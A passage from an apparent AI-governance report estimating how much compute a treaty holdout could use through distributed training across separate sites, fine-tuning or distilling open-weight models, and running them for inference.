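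A private or state-owned operator in a holdout may not have to publish anything, and a coalition regulator can't demand its contracts. The coalition could make its own companies report the chips they rent abroad, which would identify some of those in use. The rest might be idle, or in use by a customer the coalition doesn't know about.

Without the contracts, a coalition can calculate an upper limit by assuming that one customer gets the whole site for as long as a run is worth doing. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, would supply about 690,000 accelerator-months in 8.5 months. At 40% utilisation, that is 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 2.4 × 10^26 in three months. At the 12% to 22.5% utilisation estimated for the LongCat run, the 8.5-month total would be between 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper limit will often be much too high, since Huawei may need most of those chips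 for its own customers. But a coalition that subtracts chips for tenants it can't confirm would be relying on the holdout's word.

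## When separate sites can train one model together

Measuring a gap by its largest campus, or by the accelerator-months one campus can supply, assumes that a training run stays in one place. On that assumption, a holdout with 100,000 H100e at one site is far more worrying than one with the same hardware spread across twenty. If distant sites can train one model together, the difference may be small, and a treaty limit on campus size would achieve little.

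How well separate sites can train one model together depends mainly on the links between them. A few large campuses joined by dedicated optical fibre could, in theory, train a model almost as well as a single campus, and Microsoft and Google have built networks for this purpose. Many small sites on ordinary internet connections need a different training method, which has so far produced much smaller models.

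### Keeping distant campuses in step

The simplest way to spread a training run over several campuses is data parallelism, in which each campus has a full copy of the model. Each campus processes a share of every batch of text in proportion to its computing power, and the campuses average their proposed adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. A single campus would do the same calculation, so the model is no worse, but chips spend time waiting for the exchange.

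Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case, in which data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States are joined by 4,800 km of fibre and use 10 gigawatts in total. It estimates that they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days.

Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens. It used that batch size because larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. Training would take 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. To avoid lengthening the run by more than 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second.

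A signal takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre. Sending the adjustments takes most of the remaining time, and each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

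A run of 10^26 FLOP needs much less. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, and the sites exchange 800 GB of adjustments at each step. 10^26 FLOP is enough to train this model on about 42 trillion tokens. If the run lasts three months and each batch has 63 million tokens, the largest batch size DeepSeek used for its V3 model, each step takes about 12 seconds. For the exchange to add only 5% to that time, the sites need a link of about 11 terabits per second. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibres can carry 51 terabits per second.

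New fibre could still be a noticeable expense for a run of this size. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre, a 1,000 km route costs $53 million to install, while renting the chips for the run would cost $110 million to $220 million. Later runs could use the same fibre, though.

The 5% delay is a design target rather than a measurement, and it excludes time lost when a link fails. A test by Nvidia provides some evidence that the method works over long distances. According to Epoch AI, the company used it in May 2025 to train a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

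### What Google and Microsoft have disclosed

Google has trained leading models across several data centres since at least 2023. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, with synchronous data parallelism between groups of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that it isn't clear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were.

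Google used the same approach for a later family of models, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It divided the work among several "pods" of 8,960 TPUs each, housed in multiple data centres that Epoch AI describes as nearby buildings. Each pod had a peak speed of roughly 4,200 H100e, which makes it about as large as one of the 5,000-chip sites in the scattered holdout, though the holdout's sites might be farther apart and have worse links.

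Google now advertises much larger combinations. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) state in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) explain in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that traffic between sites uses the network that also connects chips to storage. The faster network reserved for traffic between chips stays within the data centre. These figures describe what the equipment can do, and Google has not reported a run on a million chips.

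Microsoft has linked a data centre in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta and plans to connect more. The two are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some repurposed. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as working together on one training job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Microsoft did not name a model it had trained this way.

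Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company is connecting sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at a single facility, and Siman-Tov and Singh give the same reason for Google. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that the equipment makers Cisco and Marvell are also developing networks to connect distant data centres.

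Developers still concentrate hardware where they can. Meta, for example, has built a gigawatt-scale "supercluster" called Prometheus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models. According to Epoch AI, splitting training across distant sites adds long links that can fail, takes extra engineering to coordinate, and requires permits in several places. A future training method might also require more communication than long links can handle. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses before resorting to combining distant ones.

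### What fibre does for a split campus

A holdout may not have that choice, because its hardware may already be spread out or its government may have split it up for protection. The UAE, for example, plans to split its campus. If ten sites shared the projected 2.02 million H100e equally, each could do 6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. If fibre connected the sites and communication delays slowed training by 5%, together they could do 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost as much as the original campus. The split would offer some protection against missiles, but it would do little to ease a coalition's concern about the largest possible run.

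China's known campuses at Horinger, Wuhu, Ulanqab and Zhangbei have about 214,000 H100e in total. At 40% utilisation and with a 5% delay, they could do 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, more than was used to train Grok 4. Horinger alone could do 2.4 × 10^26. At the lower utilisation estimated for LongCat, the combined figure falls to between 1.8 × 10^26 and 3.4 × 10^26. The sites also have several owners and chips from different makers, which would make a joint run harder.

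### Training apart and averaging the results

Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for campuses to exchange adjustments after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

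The alternative is to exchange results less often. Researchers first did this with a method called local SGD, short for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model in small steps. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind developed a version for language models called DiLoCo, or Distributed Low-Communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
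2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for H steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the new version.

For M sites, the fourth step is:

average change = (change at site 1 + change at site 2 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

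In the simplest form of local SGD, the sites add their average change to the old model. DiLoCo instead treats that average as a suggested direction and carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. In its developers' tests, this produced much better models than plain averaging. Setting H as high as 500, which cuts the traffic to one five-hundredth, reduced performance only slightly.

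The loss occurs because each copy trains alone for H steps and moves in a direction that suits its own data, so averaging the copies cancels some of their progress. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 sites suggests they would need six times as much compute as a single cluster.

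DiLoCo's exchanges are rare, but each one involves the whole model, and the chips wait until it finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a way to spread out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times. A site sends one fragment's changes, keeps training while it waits for the average, and merges the result a few steps later. The method also rounds the changes to 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI puts the combined saving at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

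These methods can fail when developers use only parts of them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to keep training during the exchange without dividing the model into fragments. In two tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after about 500 and 900 steps, and the paper concludes that the fragments were crucial for stable training. On slow links, training during the exchange also saved little time, because the sites could safely work ahead by only about five steps.

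### Letting each site work at its own pace

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps every site on the same schedule, so one slow or broken site can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to a central coordinator. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the coordinator collects it from the sites that are ready and waits briefly for others. It combines their versions, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that breaks down misses some updates and rejoins later.

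Researchers compared decoupled training on eight independent groups of chips with ordinary training, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the longest test, which trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the average score on text benchmarks was 69.8% for the decoupled version and 70.1% for the ordinary one. This small gap and the 1.5-fold loss of compute that Epoch AI reports for eight sites could both be right, because a moderate loss of compute may change benchmark averages by less than a point.

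The system also handled chips of different speeds. In a run that mixed two generations of TPU, the slowest sites were at least 18% slower than the fastest, yet the model scored about as well as one trained in lockstep. This makes it easier to combine old and new hardware in a holdout. But the test used only Google chips, so it doesn't show whether Huawei and Nvidia chips can work together.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes another trial, in which Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. Google did not publish a separate quality comparison for this model. In a simulation of eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

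Dividing a run can save compute on very large clusters, where hardware fails often. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups kept 88% of their time productive, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could continue without its failed chips. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. At that size, the time saved could offset part of the loss from averaging. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

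### The largest public runs

The largest well-documented training run over the internet is Covenant-72B, in which volunteers and paid contributors trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged results in about 70 seconds. Software scored the contributions and combined those of up to 20 participants per round, 16.9 on average.

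The exchange was fast because participants sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each, which reduced the data by a factor of 146. They saved what they hadn't sent and added it to later rounds, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

The table compares Covenant-72B with other public tests of training on separate sites or independent groups of chips.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Arrangement | Quality |
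|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Internet, up to 14 sites | Similar to a conventionally trained model with similar compute |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Internet | Below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests |
| Google's longest benchmark test | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Eight independent groups of chips | 69.8%, against 70.1% for ordinary training |
| Google's long-distance trial | 12 billion | Not disclosed | Four US regions | No separate comparison |
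| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet, up to 20 sites | Mixed results against conventionally trained models |

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 2 led 84.3% to 80.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since found better training data. Covenant-72B could therefore match it in 2026 even if training over the internet made the model worse.

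Covenant-72B's training run was still far smaller than a frontier run. It took the equivalent of 480 accelerator-months. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 21 times the compute it used, a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 200 times as much, and Grok 4's run took about 1,000 times as much.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out in December 2024. That is roughly fivefold a year, about the same rate as frontier runs and so too slow to catch up with them.

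Epoch AI thought that much larger runs over the internet were technically feasible, but doubted that such projects would gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It compared them with Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, which at its peak had enough computing power for a 100-day run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That doubt is much less reassuring about holdouts than about volunteers. A government or large company that already has 100,000 chips at twenty sites doesn't need to recruit anyone. Its sites could also hold much bigger models. In DiLoCo, each site normally needs a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up about 1.2 terabytes, which is most of the memory of eight B200s. A site with 5,000 H100s has 400 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with several trillion parameters.

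### Adding up the sites

A coalition can estimate what scattered hardware could do together by adding up the sites and discounting the total:

pooled capacity = efficiency factor × (H100e at site 1 + H100e at site 2 + …)

The efficiency factor is the size of the single campus that could train an equally good model in the same time, divided by the total hardware at the separate sites. It accounts for both the time chips spend waiting and the progress lost through averaging. If the only loss is a 5% delay, the factor is about 0.95. If averaging across eight sites loses as much progress as a 1.5-fold cut in compute would, the factor is 0.67 before counting any waiting. Covenant-72B's participants spent 94.5% of the time computing, but that figure leaves out the progress lost through averaging, so the run's efficiency factor is probably lower.

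Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each and suppose that training across all of them costs 30% more than training in one place. If the extra cost is all chip time, the efficiency factor is 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77, and the 100,000 chips do the work of about 77,000 on a single campus. In three months, they could do 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. One site could do only 1.5 × 10^25, so measuring the gap by its largest site would understate it 15-fold.

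Scher and Thiergart chose the hypothetical 30% figure to show that a state could tolerate a substantial penalty. Epoch AI's pattern for DiLoCo gives a more pessimistic estimate. If every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, twenty sites need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single site. The table shows how much the choice between these estimates matters.

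| Assumption for 20 sites of 5,000 H100s | Efficiency factor | Equivalent single campus | Three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated fibre with a 5% delay | 0.95 | 95,000 H100s | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30% extra cost (Scher and Thiergart) | 0.77 | 77,000 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| DiLoCo loss extended to 20 sites | 0.56 | 56,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Just enough for 10^26 FLOP | 0.33 | 33,000 | 10^26 |
| Sites cannot work together | None | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

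This holdout could reach 10^26 FLOP in three months unless splitting training across separate sites tripled the compute needed, and all the estimates of that increase are lower. A coalition that dismisses the holdout because its largest site is small is therefore assuming that the sites can't work together at all or that their owners won't try.

The estimates for slow links are still uncertain because the public experiments used far fewer chips than this holdout has. Large sites finish their H steps sooner, so they need faster connections to avoid waiting. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that Decoupled DiLoCo did better relative to ordinary training as models grew. Covenant-72B also combined up to 20 participants at once, the same as the number of sites in this example, though training across sites hundreds of times more powerful than those participants is unproven.

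Hardware scattered over thousands of very small sites is less useful, because averaging loses more progress and each site has less memory. Rahman (2026) concluded from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could still pool small sites to train models above the sizes named in current laws, although the cost rises with scale and the results rely heavily on extrapolation.

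Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments focus on tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than on finding data centres. A coalition could then apply the efficiency factor to the total number of chips, even if it didn't know how they were divided among sites.

The total should include only sites that one developer could use at the same time. Distance is a minor obstacle, since 10,000 km of fibre delays a signal by about 50 milliseconds, less than half a percent of a 12-second training step. Sites in different holdouts could therefore train one model together if their owners agreed.

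## What is enough for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A holdout with twenty small sites might not need to pre-train a model. Some developers publish their models' weights (the parameters that training has adjusted), and anyone who downloads them can continue training where the developer stopped. This further training can take anywhere from a few chip-hours to more compute than the original pre-training.

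### What a holdout can download

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

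Open models lag further behind the frontier on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The longer figure may be more accurate because developers can't train on private questions. These comparisons also leave out stronger models that leading developers have not released.

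Even ten months is a short delay if a coalition is worried about a particular capability. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working exploits for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received. A holdout can get that capability by downloading the model, without training anything.

Downloading an open-weight model also saves a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 5,800 accelerator-months. It scores about the same on the Capabilities Index as Grok 4, which took an estimated 86 times as much compute. In July 2026 Moonshot announced the much larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot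 published.

### Jobs that take a few accelerator-months

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to imitate them. As in pre-training, this takes about six operations per active parameter per token.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 100 million tokens of examples therefore takes about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100e could do in 14 hours. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because at 16 bytes per parameter the job needs the memory of about 210 H100s. Together, those chips could in theory finish the job in four minutes.

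Parameter-efficient tuning needs far less memory. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside each large one:

new matrix = original matrix + B × A

A 7,000 by 7,000 original matrix has 49 million entries. If B is 7,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 7,000, the developer trains only 224,000 numbers, less than 0.5% of that total. The chips still have to hold the full model, but they no longer store proposed adjustments and running averages for the frozen weights. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K2.5 fits in the memory of 26 H100s, though training needs some additional memory for working space. LoRA reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, because each example must still pass forward and backward through the whole model.

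Distillation is similar to supervised fine-tuning, except that a stronger model writes the examples. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the roughly 4 billion tokens that are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 would take 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.8 accelerator-months. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have obtained from Claude would take about 19 accelerator-months. The company that runs the stronger model provides the compute for generating the examples, so a developer in a holdout needs chips only for training.

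Small models lose a good deal of performance in distillation. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while smaller models trained on its outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than on other work.

### Reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training

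Some reinforcement learning takes just as little compute. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build other agents, gives an agent four Nvidia GB300 chips for 12 hours, or about 0.17 accelerator-months, to train the small model GLM-4.7-Flash. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model on 64 H200s, which supply 64 accelerator-months per month of use.

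Commercial developers now use far more. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor says that its own additional training and reinforcement learning used 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If the remaining 15% is the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, Cursor added 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 33,000 accelerator-months. That is nearly six times Kimi K2.5's compute and more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

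The figure for Composer 2 is less certain. A Cursor employee said roughly a quarter of the "pretraining" came from the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). If he meant a quarter of all the compute, Cursor added about 17,000 accelerator-months.

| Further training | FLOP | Accelerator-months |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 100 million tokens, Kimi K2.5 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.01 |
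| Supervised fine-tuning, 100 million tokens, Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, GLM-4.7-Flash (from chip time) | — | 0.17 |
| Distillation, 4 billion tokens, 32 billion parameters | 7.7 × 10^20 | 0.8 |
| Distillation, 100 billion tokens, 32 billion active parameters | 1.9 × 10^22 | 19 |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 |

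Both Composer figures include continued pre-training, mostly on code, and Cursor has not disclosed how much of the compute went to reinforcement learning. The real chip time could be higher than in the table, because reinforcement learning usually achieves less than 40% utilisation, or lower, because Cursor used faster 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Still, the estimates fit a wider trend that Transformer reported in 2025, in which the cost of post-training (everything after pre-training) was becoming comparable with that of pre-training.

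A holdout with one site of 5,000 H100e would need 20 months for a 10^26 FLOP pre-training run. The same site would need less than seven months to do as much training as Cursor added to Composer 2.5, and a few days at most for any of the smaller jobs.

### Why the chips can be far apart

*ROSE* (2026) describes the usual cycle of reinforcement learning for models that work as agents:

1. A group of closely linked chips, the trainer, sends out the model's current weights.
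2. Other machines load these weights and make several attempts at each task, such as fixing a bug.
3. A program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
4. The trainer receives the attempts and their scores.
5. It adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts, and the cycle starts again.

For Composer 2, Cursor compared each attempt with the others at the same task:

weight given to an attempt = its score − average score for that task

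If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success scores 1, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's attempts at tasks. In one coding experiment in *PEARL* (2026), this took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs as the trainer had. But the machines that generate attempts don't need to communicate with each other, and they need less memory than the trainer because they only run the model. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (Hugging Face, 2026) surveyed 16 open-source libraries that put generation and training on separate groups of chips so that neither has to wait for the other. *ROSE* goes further and borrows chips that normally serve users.

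The attempts are mostly text, which is quick to send, but sending new weights to every machine is harder. *AuroraRL* (2026) found in tests that sending a full copy of even an 8-billion-parameter model over a decentralised network took more than 100 seconds, much longer than making the attempts.

Developers can avoid this by sending only the weights that have changed. Reinforcement learning makes very small adjustments, most of which disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* says more than 98% of the weights stay identical from one version to the next. In its example, the average update is 20.3 GiB, compared with 1,024 GiB for the full model. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the update takes about three minutes to send, while the full model takes nearly two and a half hours. Fireworks sells this service, but other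 researchers report similar savings. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduced the data sent 32- to 54-fold, and up to about 100-fold after further compression.

Distant machines still work with slightly outdated weights. Many kinds of reinforcement learning can tolerate this, but *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that others tolerate little delay, including distillation in which a teacher model corrects the student's own latest attempts.

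### Two runs on scattered machines

The start-up Prime Intellect tried this arrangement with volunteers' hardware in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which ran over two weeks and started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A central cluster updated the weights, while contributors around the world generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems.

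For each round, contributors supplied 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. Relay servers took an average of 14 minutes to send out the full 62 GB of weights. Enough checked attempts for the next round were ready 22 minutes later in one experiment and 29 minutes later in the other. The trainer took about 22 minutes to process a round, and it was rarely idle because it worked on attempts generated with weights at least two rounds old. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a lag of up to four rounds did no visible harm.

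Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this ratio to rise as developers use harder problems. When all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, they have zero weight in the update, so the team discarded those problems and generated more attempts until it had a full batch.

Prime Intellect also had to check that strangers had run the right model. A government or company that owns all its sites could skip that step.

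Cursor later used the method on a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main training job used GPUs in three regions, and clusters in the US and Europe generated attempts. Each model update was a few gigabytes, and the clusters downloaded it from ordinary cloud storage without a direct link to the trainer.

These runs suggest how a holdout might divide the work. A developer that did 33,000 accelerator-months of reinforcement learning in three months, with the same ratio as INTELLECT-2, would need 11,000 H100e in total, but only 2,000 would have to be in one place. The other 9,000 could be spread across several sites or countries. A holdout's total hardware is therefore a better guide to what it can do with reinforcement learning than the size of the largest uncovered campus.

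A developer that copied Cursor's whole recipe would need a bigger main site, because continued pre-training needs closely linked chips unless the developer uses a method such as DiLoCo. Training a coding agent also takes many ordinary servers, because each attempt needs a computer to work on. Cursor's system can run hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster, and a count in H100e leaves them out.

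### How much the base model limits the result

One reason not to worry about fine-tuning is that it may only bring out abilities the base model already has. If the model never succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. If fine-tuning is limited in this way, a holdout would be stuck near the level of the best model it could download.

The Composer 2 report cites several papers arguing that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. If so, training should raise the average score but leave the best score from many attempts at the same task about the same. Cursor's researchers tracked both scores during training, and both rose. They concluded that the model was finding correct solutions to more problems as well as choosing more reliably.

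The test is suggestive, but a model can pass it without learning anything entirely new. Suppose training raises the success rate on a task from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 1% to 40%, even though the base model could already do the task occasionally. A coalition might not care whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable, since a model that breaks into a network once in 20 attempts is far more useful to an attacker than one that succeeds once in 1,000.

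The size of the improvement depends a lot on the test. On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2%, though behind GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, hardly better than the 73.0% Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. (Cursor measured only 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 with its own setup.)

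Composer 2.5 also improved on the public tests, with the same base model. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark, both within a point of Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored much higher on Terminal-Bench, at 82.7%. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an outside index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company could therefore bring a published model close to the frontier in at least one field with enough further training.

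The base model still matters. Cursor ran the same reinforcement learning on three versions of a smaller model, and the versions that started with lower loss on code ended with higher rewards. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on QwQ-32B, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and the score on a test of following instructions fell. Jaghouar and colleagues thought larger gains would probably need a better base model or better training tasks.

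Cursor has also decided to stop relying on Kimi K2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. By the estimate above, that would be about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 390,000 accelerator-months. A holdout limited to fine-tuning could not do the same, but it could switch to a better base model whenever someone published one.

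### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model when it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies modifying a model will reach this level only in exceptional circumstances.

If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original training compute, its threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The new provider's duties cover only its own modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model.

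A coalition could borrow this rule and check whether a holdout has enough uncovered compute to exceed a third of the training compute of the best published model. For Kimi K2.5, a third is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,900 accelerator-months, which 640 H100e can supply in three months. Cursor's training is estimated to have used about nine times this amount for Composer 2 and about 17 times for Composer 2.5. If Kimi K3's pre-training took the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP suggested earlier, a third would be about 8,000 accelerator-months, which 2,700 H100e can supply in three months. Nearly any holdout with a modern AI data centre would therefore have enough.

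The rule's threshold rises with the size of the base model, but a coalition would probably want to be stricter about changes to a stronger model. If someone published a model that took as much compute to train as Grok 4, a developer could add up to 167,000 accelerator-months of training without exceeding a third of that compute. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, and one proposal would set it at 10^23 FLOP of post-training, or 100 accelerator-months.

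Neither limit would catch distillation on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 19 accelerator-months. The coalition could instead add the original model's compute to the modifier's, but then Kimi K3 would count as a new model above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after 14 hours of fine-tuning on one H100e.

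## What is enough to run models at scale

A holdout that has trained, fine-tuned or downloaded a model still needs hardware to run it, but the minimum is tiny compared with what any large training run needs. Above that minimum, no particular amount of hardware counts as enough, because each extra server just lets the operator run more copies or serve more users.

Running one copy of a model requires enough memory to hold its weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes about one terabyte (TB). A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1.13 TB, so it can barely hold the model. That server counts as only eight H100e and would need about a thousand years for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Almost any gap in the coalition's coverage therefore allows some use of the best open-weight models.

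### Prefill and decode

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Both stages take about two operations per active parameter per token, but decode is much slower. Suppose an eight-chip H200 server runs Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. A 10,000-token prompt takes 6.4 × 10^14 operations, or about 0.2 seconds at 40% utilisation. The chips must also read the weights from memory, but they can do that once for the whole prompt, in about 0.03 seconds.

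An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about the same number of operations. But the chips have to read 32 gigabytes (GB) of weights again for every token, and the server's memory can deliver about 38 TB per second. This sets a limit on speed:

fastest decode for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The limit here is 1,200 tokens per second, so generating the answer takes at least 8 seconds, 40 times as long as processing the prompt. The arithmetic for each token could take about a hundredth as long as reading the weights, so the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

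Operators waste less time reading weights when they serve many users together, because the chips read the weights once for everyone's next token. Different tokens need different parts of Kimi K2.5, so for a batch of 200 users the chips must read nearly all the weights at each step, which takes about 27 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most 37 tokens per second, but together they get up to 7,400, six times what one user could get alone.

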